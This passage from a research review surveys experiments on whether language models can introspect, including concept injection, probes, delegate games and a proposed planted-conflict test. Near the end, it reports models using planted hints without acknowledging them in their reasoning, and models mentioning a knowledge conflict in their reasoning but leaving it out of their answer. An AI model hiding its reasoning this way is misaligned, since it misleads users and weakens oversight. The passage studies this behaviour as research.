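gap closed = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

In a version that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an alternative source, the raw gains for the three original models were only 0.015–0.034. The largest gain, 0.034 for Gemma on TriviaQA, closed 6.8% of the gap. This implies AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own activations and 0.50 for the best alternative, so even the better probe did little better than guessing.

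These figures are averages over layers. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about layers 10–15 onwards, which fits the idea that the advantage comes from retrieving facts. At the best layer, Gemma's gain on TriviaQA was 0.081. On one of the mathematics datasets, the other models' activations did better at most layers, although each comparison had only 142–216 questions on which the models disagreed.

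Using only questions on which the models disagree also puts the other model at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations signal that Gemma will succeed, that signal is misleading about Llama on every question that Gemma gets right and Llama gets wrong. The gap is still evidence that activations carry information specific to each model, but it probably exaggerates how much that information would help on ordinary questions.

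The researchers also reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the model's activations for those words alone. On the factual datasets, these probes achieved 54–75% of the original probes' improvement over chance. A model could therefore hedge fairly well by following the rare-name rule, which is based on how familiar the names are.

This test can miss a conflict because it predicts whether an answer will be right, not whether the model has a competing one. Like probes in general, it also doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it hedges. All the models tested were fairly small, and larger ones might have more information about their own errors.

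### Changing the state and reading the report

A more direct test of grounding is to alter a model's activations and see whether its report changes. Lindsey did this by injecting concepts such as "dust". He recorded a model's activations when it was asked about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial succeeded only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't be relying on its own odd output, and then identified the concept.

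Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. But the ability was fragile. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept.

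Other researchers found similar effects in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could often detect that something was wrong without knowing what. When the models guessed, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Such a model might notice a conflict about Douglass but be unable to give the two years. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light training raised detection to 95.5%. The trained models named the right concept 71.2% of the time and gave no false alarms. But the training may have taught them a specific trick rather than revealed a general ability.

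It is also unclear what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone but put an instruction in the prompt, such as to be obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when they had the option to report a manipulated prompt instead, neither model could reliably tell it from an injected thought. The models may have detected that something was unusual, rather than that their activations had been changed. The researchers couldn't test this on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

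The same paper re-examined an experiment on context conflict. Models had to choose among three categories to predict how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact, such as Paris as the capital of France, and how strongly they favoured a false answer in the prompt, such as Rome. The table compares their accuracy with that of a simple probe given only the initial encodings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome".

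| | Strength of remembered fact | Strength of false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 54% |
| Probe on two words, Llama | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 42% |
| Probe on two words, Gemma | 57% | 50% |

The probe did at least as well without any information about the conflict, perhaps because the encodings reflect how common a name is, which is the rare-name problem again. So although the experiment was designed to test introspection, the models' success is no evidence that they used information about their internal conflict.

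### Comparing the behaviour with the report

Injecting a concept puts a model in a state it would never reach in normal use. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead looked for signs that a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour come from the same source. They trained small add-on modules for Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as which washing machine to buy. Each character had hidden preferences about price, noise and other features. They never trained the model to describe these preferences.

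The model learned to follow the intended preferences before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

The team used the two stages to build 32 matched pairs of models, each with one model that gave accurate descriptions and one that didn't. They estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to describing. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 is an exact match. This comparison could help test reports that nobody can check directly, because it doesn't require reading them. However, every accurate model came from the later stage of training and every inaccurate one from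 the earlier stage, so something else that changed during training may explain part of the difference.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe what it has learned only if the information is available early enough in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. This could make it hard for a model to report conflicts in its knowledge. In the invented-biographies experiment, signs of uncertainty appeared only in the last few layers, which may be too late to affect how the model begins its sentence.

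### Games that reward knowing what you know

Researchers test animals' self-knowledge by letting them skip trials they are unsure about, because animals can't say what they know. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea for language models. In its Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The model's goal is to maximise the team's score, so it gains nothing by merely sounding modest.

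Ackerman checked whether models chose to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly was 0.3, after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Because a model can be confident but wrong, he also compared its choices with how uncertain its answer probabilities had been. On this comparison, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

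The models often relied on misleading cues. Several handed their teammate more of the numerical questions, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which questions to hand over well enough for the team to beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

The Second Chance Game is closer to the problem of conflicting answers. A model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing the original. To succeed, it must work out what it would have answered. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answer in this game with how often they changed it when told only that the answer had been lost.

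Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best did so only about half as much as they should have. When they switched, most models usually chose their second choice from the earlier test, so they seem to have some access to a competing answer. Random guessing, picking implausible options and adding noise couldn't explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of multiple-choice questions.

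These games can underestimate what a model knows about itself. OpenAI's models tended to answer questions themselves even when the teammate was better, which may reflect their training rather than a lack of self-knowledge. The games can also overestimate self-knowledge if developers have taught a model which subjects it is bad at. A model that plays well may still not tell users when it is uncertain, because choosing an action and describing uncertainty are different skills. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better.

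### A proposal: plant a conflict and ask about it

None of these experiments tests whether a model can report two conflicting facts in its own memory. Parts of them could be combined into one that does. The following design is a proposal, not a completed experiment:

1. Invent several hundred people and write biographies of them. For one group, give two different universities in separate biographies. For a second group, always give the same university. For a third, never mention one.
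2. Train two copies of a model on the biographies. Where one copy reads contradictory biographies of a person, the other reads the same number of consistent ones. Swap the roles for half of these people, so that each copy has conflicts that the other lacks.
3. Sample answers repeatedly to check that the planting worked. A copy with a conflict should give both universities, and its counterpart should give only one.
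4. Ask both copies where each person studied and whether they have learned conflicting information about it. Score how often they report a conflict and whether they name the right two universities.
5. Repeat the questions in wordings and languages that didn't appear in the training.

Any training in how to report conflicts should use people who aren't in the test, since otherwise the model could memorise which names to hedge about. Both copies of the model should also be trained on the same number of biographies. In the original experiment, the clean copy was trained on less text, so the names were less familiar to it, and that alone could have affected its reports.

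The three groups help show what a model is detecting. The table gives made-up results for three kinds of model. Each figure is the share of people about whom the model reports a conflict.

| | Two universities | One university | No university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges about every unfamiliar name | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Detects only that it is unsure | 70% | 5% | 70% |
| Detects the conflict | 70% | 5% | 5% |

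The names are equally unfamiliar in every column, so the rare-name rule can't produce the second or third row. An outside model that sees only the question can't produce them either, because the question doesn't indicate which people have conflicting biographies.

Researchers could then test whether the report depends on the conflict. If it does, removing the attention heads that support one of the universities should make the model report a conflict less often, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads should have much less effect.

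A harder version of the test would train the model on English biographies that name only one university and German biographies that name only the other. If the model reports the conflict when asked in English, it must have drawn on what it learned in German. If it doesn't, the fact it learned in German may never have become active.

Even with a good result, the model might have recalled the two universities one after the other and noticed that they differ, which wouldn't show that it has a separate ability to monitor its own state. This hardly matters to a user, because the report would be accurate and grounded either way. A bigger concern is that planted conflicts are recent, evenly balanced and about people with no other history. Researchers should therefore vary the balance too, for example by giving one university in nine biographies and the other in one.

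A bad result would also be ambiguous. The model might be too small to report its state accurately, since only the largest Qwen3 model that Atkinson and colleagues tested began to describe its new preferences accurately after ordinary training. Or it might detect the conflict but not have learned to mention it.

### Does visible reasoning help?

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a conflict that its answer leaves out. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested models on documents that contradicted what they had learned. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. A developer who reads the reasoning could catch these omissions and train the model to tell the user about the conflict.

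Reasoning that doesn't mention a conflict is much weaker evidence about the model's internal state than reasoning that does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't acknowledge them in their reasoning. A competing date could likewise influence a model without appearing in its reasoning.

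Even accurate remarks in the reasoning may not come from the model's internal state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged the temperature setting used to generate their text. Another model that read the same prompt and text did equally well, so the models were probably relying on the text's style.

In the planted-conflict test, researchers should therefore run both copies with reasoning on and off. If a copy reports conflicts only with reasoning on, it probably has to write down both universities before it can compare them. Its reports would then fail Lindsey's internality condition, but this would still be a practical way to report conflicts, and a developer could check the reports against the reasoning.
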